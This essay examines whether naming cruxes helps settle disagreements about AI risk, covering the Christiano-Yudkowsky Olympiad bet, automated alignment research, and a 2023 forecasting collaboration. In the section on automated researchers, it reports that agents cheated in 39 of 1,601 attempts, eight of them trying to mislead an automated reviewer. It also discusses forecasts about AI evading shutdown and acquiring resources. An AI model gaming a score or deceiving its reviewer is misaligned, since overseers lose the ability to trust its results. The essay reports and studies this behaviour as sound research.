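In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explained that this was just enough for gold. Both models missed the sixth problem, which was much harder than the others, so Christiano did better on his 4% forecast. According to a comment on his post, he confirmed that the gold counted, and a market on the betting site Manifold resolved to yes. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability Christiano had, which earned him one bit of credit. Christiano at first suggested that a reader who trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, but he withdrew this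 because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

Before the 2025 contest, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had made the classic error of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field were. Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled and, he hoped, write it up. Neither seems to have done so, and Christiano does not appear to have said whether he now gives hard takeoff a probability of 50%. One reader of Christiano's post had lost track of which underlying views the bet was meant to test.

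### Can AI do alignment research?

Ngo's crux about alignment research was harder to test in 2021, but AI agents now do some of that research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each one proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models.

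On the seven failures for which human researchers contributed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

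Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Ngo had hoped for something like this, with AIs helping to align their successors before they became too dangerous to use.

Yudkowsky had listed writing AI code among the especially dangerous tasks, and these agents wrote and ran training code without causing a disaster. This is evidence against a strong reading of his claim, that any useful automated alignment research would first require extreme levels of alignment. But he was talking about research good enough to save the world, and making a small model less sycophantic is a much easier task. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the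 same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer.

All ten failures had benchmarks, so the agents could check their progress automatically. Many alignment problems have no such check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on these problems because people may fail to notice their errors. Ngo had identified this difficulty in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked him to guess why science would be thornier than theorem-proving, he said that humans have to judge the results of science, while a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor.

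AI is still poor at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error was about ten points, so that model may have done little better than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would work.

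Ngo was therefore right that AI could speed up some alignment research before it became too dangerous to use. We don't yet know whether it can also speed up work on problems whose solutions nobody knows how to score, and his optimism depended on that too.

### Can AI prove theorems without wanting anything else?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. Nobody has a readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem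 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

The proof does not count against Yudkowsky, though it looks like a victory for Ngo. Ngo had expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while it was still far from fully general, and he had guessed that Yudkowsky disagreed. But in a 2021 comment on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was much less comfortable with an AI designing nanomachinery. He added that the Riemann hypothesis had already come up in his debate with Christiano.

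The proof is weaker evidence on whether AI can be highly intelligent without being agentic. Ngo had imagined a system that understood only mathematics, or perhaps a few other sciences. Claude is a general-purpose model, and versions of it also planned and ran experiments for Chen and colleagues. Models seem to have become good at mathematics and at long practical projects together, as Yudkowsky's analogy with red and blue cars would suggest.

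They might still be separable in a system that someone deliberately trained only on mathematics. A system that can carry out a long project also doesn't necessarily want power. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A proof-checker can confirm that the argument is valid, but it can't reveal what goals, if any, Claude had while working on it. To test Ngo's idea, researchers would need to agree on what a less agentic system would do differently, and he and Yudkowsky never settled that.

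## Does naming cruxes lead to evidence, or stand in for it?

The MIRI conversations were a hard test of naming cruxes, because the participants were arguing about machines nobody had built. CFAR had taught double crux to people with more ordinary disagreements. When Lewis published his objection in 2017, Sabien replied that CFAR knew of several hundred successes. Lewis couldn't tell whether these were people who liked the technique or disagreements it had settled, and he doubted that either would prove much. CFAR's staff had invented the technique, and their income and reputation depended partly on people thinking it worked. Some participants had paid a four-figure sum to attend and had enjoyed the company, so they might praise double crux even if it did nothing. He pointed out that practitioners of complementary medicine can cite far more satisfied customers. He also read the public write-ups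 people offered as examples and couldn't find a double crux in them.

CFAR ran one informal comparison at a workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations about disagreements go wrong and what good ones need. Sabien reported, without giving figures, that the double-crux group was later noticeably better at resolving real disagreements. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into concrete observations or predictions, and this alone might explain the difference.

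Lewis's more basic complaint was that people credit double crux for the benefits of habits it requires. One defender of the method had listed many requirements, such as social skills and a willingness to change one's mind. Lewis argued that two people who meet them will have a good discussion whatever method they use, and he thought they would do even better without looking for a crux. A fair test would give two groups the same good habits and ask only one to look for cruxes. CFAR's comparison came fairly close to this, but it didn't separate the effect of looking for cruxes from the effect of being specific.

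Tyre agreed with much of this. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, and thought that most participants don't learn the skill from the workshop class. Tyre believed that most of the technique's power comes from being specific, and that the class is useful chiefly because it spreads the word "crux", so that people can ask each other in ordinary conversation what would change their minds.

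Naming a crux can lead to evidence. In one conversation that Tyre describes, two people arguing about open borders discovered that one of them expected almost no increase in immigration. They settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation. This took little effort because the numbers already existed, but such numbers seldom exist for disputes about alignment.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

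The most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a question study it together (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven participants were "concerned" about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended most of them. The other eleven were "sceptics", including nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

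The participants had eight weeks to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before suggesting cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and wrote four more detailed questions that participants spent about an hour on.

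The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides changed their views so little. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. But the study had no comparison group that discussed AI risk without looking for cruxes, so the result doesn't show whether looking for them helped or hindered.

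### How much would a crux move them?

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question with two measures. One is the value of information, which they calculate as Dai and colleagues do, but with base-10 logarithms. The figures here are in bits, to match the earlier examples.

Their illustration is a forecaster called Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. To be consistent, she must drop to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer is worth:

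H(0.20) − 0.35 × H(0.28) − 0.65 × H(0.157) ≈ 0.015 bits

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give Alice 0.72 bits of information, and this crux gives her about 2% of that. This share is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

The value of discrimination measures how far the answer would bring two people together. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Their crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. If so, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave a positive finding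 a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the method pools into 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than before, or 4.5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Their measure is how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's view and the other was right.

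The whole reduction in the expected gap comes from Blake and Yael disagreeing about what METR will find. If we use Yael's own 31.5% instead of the pooled figure, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, since nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move their view in a particular direction. This was still the best crux in the study for bringing the two sides together. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions.

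The table gives each group's median forecasts for five of the questions, with the concerned group first. The medians come from different people, so they aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

| By 2030, will... | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group find the three dangerous abilities? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
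| the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| two major powers be officially at war for a year? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% |

The sceptics' estimates were so low that they had little reason to expect a large change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that they will ever put it above 1%.

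Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One such question was about five alignment researchers: Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of them halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If so, participants who named these cruxes were relying on other people to find the evidence, much as Shlegeris relied on Soares.

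### What they disagreed about instead

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

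They also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought such arguments usually fail in a complicated world, and wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. A view about which evidence to trust resembles what Tyre calls a generating belief, because it would affect how someone judged dozens of separate questions about AI. None of the questions due by 2030 tests it directly.

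One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project objected to its focus on extinction, which the reader thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The wording explains some of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, but a large disagreement remained when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

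Academics who collaborate with their opponents report more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed people who had done so. About 34% said that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These are self-reports, so they share the weakness that Lewis saw in CFAR's. But these collaborators normally run a study together and see the results, whereas the 22 forecasters had mostly each other's arguments to consider and must wait until 2030 for many of their answers.

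### Which cruxes have resolved?

The mathematics question looks likely to resolve yes. It covered the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the Millennium Prize problems. The last two both include the Riemann hypothesis, which, as Williams reports, Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. A panel must still agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI, and no ruling seems to be public.

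The sceptics gave this outcome twice the probability that the concerned group did, but neither group expected it to matter much. By their own forecasts, it would put the median concerned participant's estimate at about 20% and the median sceptic's at 0.12%. Nobody seems to have asked them since the proof whether their estimates have changed. The forecasts may understate how much the estimates should change, because participants were imagining a solution any time before 2030, and one in 2026 is stronger evidence of fast progress.

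The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, has more results. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

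The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which included ones about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so these results don't clearly favour the experts, who were also more worried about AI. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk a person expected. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so a correlation could still appear when more of them resolve in 2030. In its account, the institute does not report whether anyone changed their estimate of the risk after seeing the results.

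### When nobody checks the crux

Nobody seems to have publicly accused alignment researchers of using cruxes as a substitute for evidence, but these cases suggest how the argument would go. Finding a crux feels like progress, and people who wanted that feeling from the conversation may stop without looking for evidence.

Sabien's essay slightly encourages people to let naming a crux stand in for evidence, by saying that finding a double crux already "counts as victory". Sabien's reason is that the two people now agree on how the conclusion depends on the crux, so whatever anyone later learns about it should shift both their views. That agreement is useful only if someone does later learn something about the crux.

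Sabien and Lewis named a crux in their own argument about double crux. Lewis suggested that they really disagreed about how often double cruxes exist, and Sabien agreed that this was crucial. Sabien considered the technique highly valuable if people could find a double crux in 40–70% of disagreements, but would lean towards giving up on it if they could find one in only 10–25%. Anyone could have started testing this by recording a hundred disagreements and counting how many had a double crux. Sabien offered to hold a public double crux with a sceptic, but Lewis replied that if several hundred reports hadn't persuaded him, one more conversation shouldn't. He asked CFAR to publish better data. Nine years later, nobody seems to have published such a count.

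Lewis also described how agreement can do harm. Two people may treat one consideration as decisive when better-informed people would treat it as one of many. If they discuss it until they agree, both will become more confident in a conclusion that rests on overestimating that consideration.

A defender of the technique can reply that this is a misuse of it, since Sabien's fifth step is to keep going until you reach something you can research or test. Christiano did roughly that before the Olympiad bet, which had probabilities and a date. Sabien and Lewis had thresholds but no date, and neither had committed to doing the counting.

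### Cruxes that resolve too late

A clear crux can still resolve too late to help a researcher choosing a project this year. The concerned group's most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It gave the median member 8.9% of the information that a crystal ball would, compared with 2.4% for the best question resolving by 2030.

The participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because an AI that useful would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because people would have to be controlling the AI well to get so much out of it. The other four wouldn't change their estimates. So for many pairs of participants, learning the growth rate wouldn't settle their disagreement until they also agreed on what it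 implied.

The natural reply is to look for an earlier sign of the same thing, as Sabien recommends when a crux is too broad to check. The METR question shows that this can work, and that a null result can be evidence, since most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. But the question would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, and people who choose cruxes because they resolve soon should expect them to be much less relevant.

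### Being wrong about what would change your mind

Naming cruxes depends on people knowing what their beliefs rest on. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

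Those were quick choices with little at stake, and the participants were explaining what they had already done, whereas someone naming a crux has thought about the subject and is predicting what they will do later. The 2023 collaboration offers more direct evidence. Its concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet in the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, including one who went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

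Their answers also changed when they thought for longer. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned forecaster said such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A researcher who had named this as a crux after ten minutes could have been wrong about which way it would move their estimate.

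Sabien's fourth step, in which people imagine the crux true and then false, is meant to catch such mistakes. It relies on the same introspection, though an hour of introspection evidently gives different answers from ten minutes. A stronger defence of naming cruxes is that a written conditional forecast lets people discover they were wrong about themselves. The inconsistency over policy came to light only because participants had recorded what they expected to do. Someone who never names a crux can be just as mistaken about their reasons, but will have no record to compare with what happened.

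### The crux that is easiest to discuss

People may also choose a crux because they know how to talk about it. Six of the questions in the 2023 collaboration had no value to the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. People who argue about AI risk often discuss these subjects, and Rosenberg and colleagues had expected some of them to matter more. Two people could learn a lot about economic growth without changing their views of the risk.

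Lewis would defend some of this, since he would rather discuss points where someone might change their mind than a deeper disagreement where nobody will. That is reasonable as long as both people remember that they have set the deeper disagreement aside. Scoring the questions helps them remember, because they are unlikely to mistake a score of zero for progress.

A question can also score zero because it is badly written. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being shut down. But a question that required four peer-reviewed examples of this moved neither group's median, and one participant explained that such examples would not be very hard to produce. The strongest crux the two groups shared was the METR question, which covered much the same behaviour but required an evaluator to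 conclude that models could succeed at it in realistic conditions.
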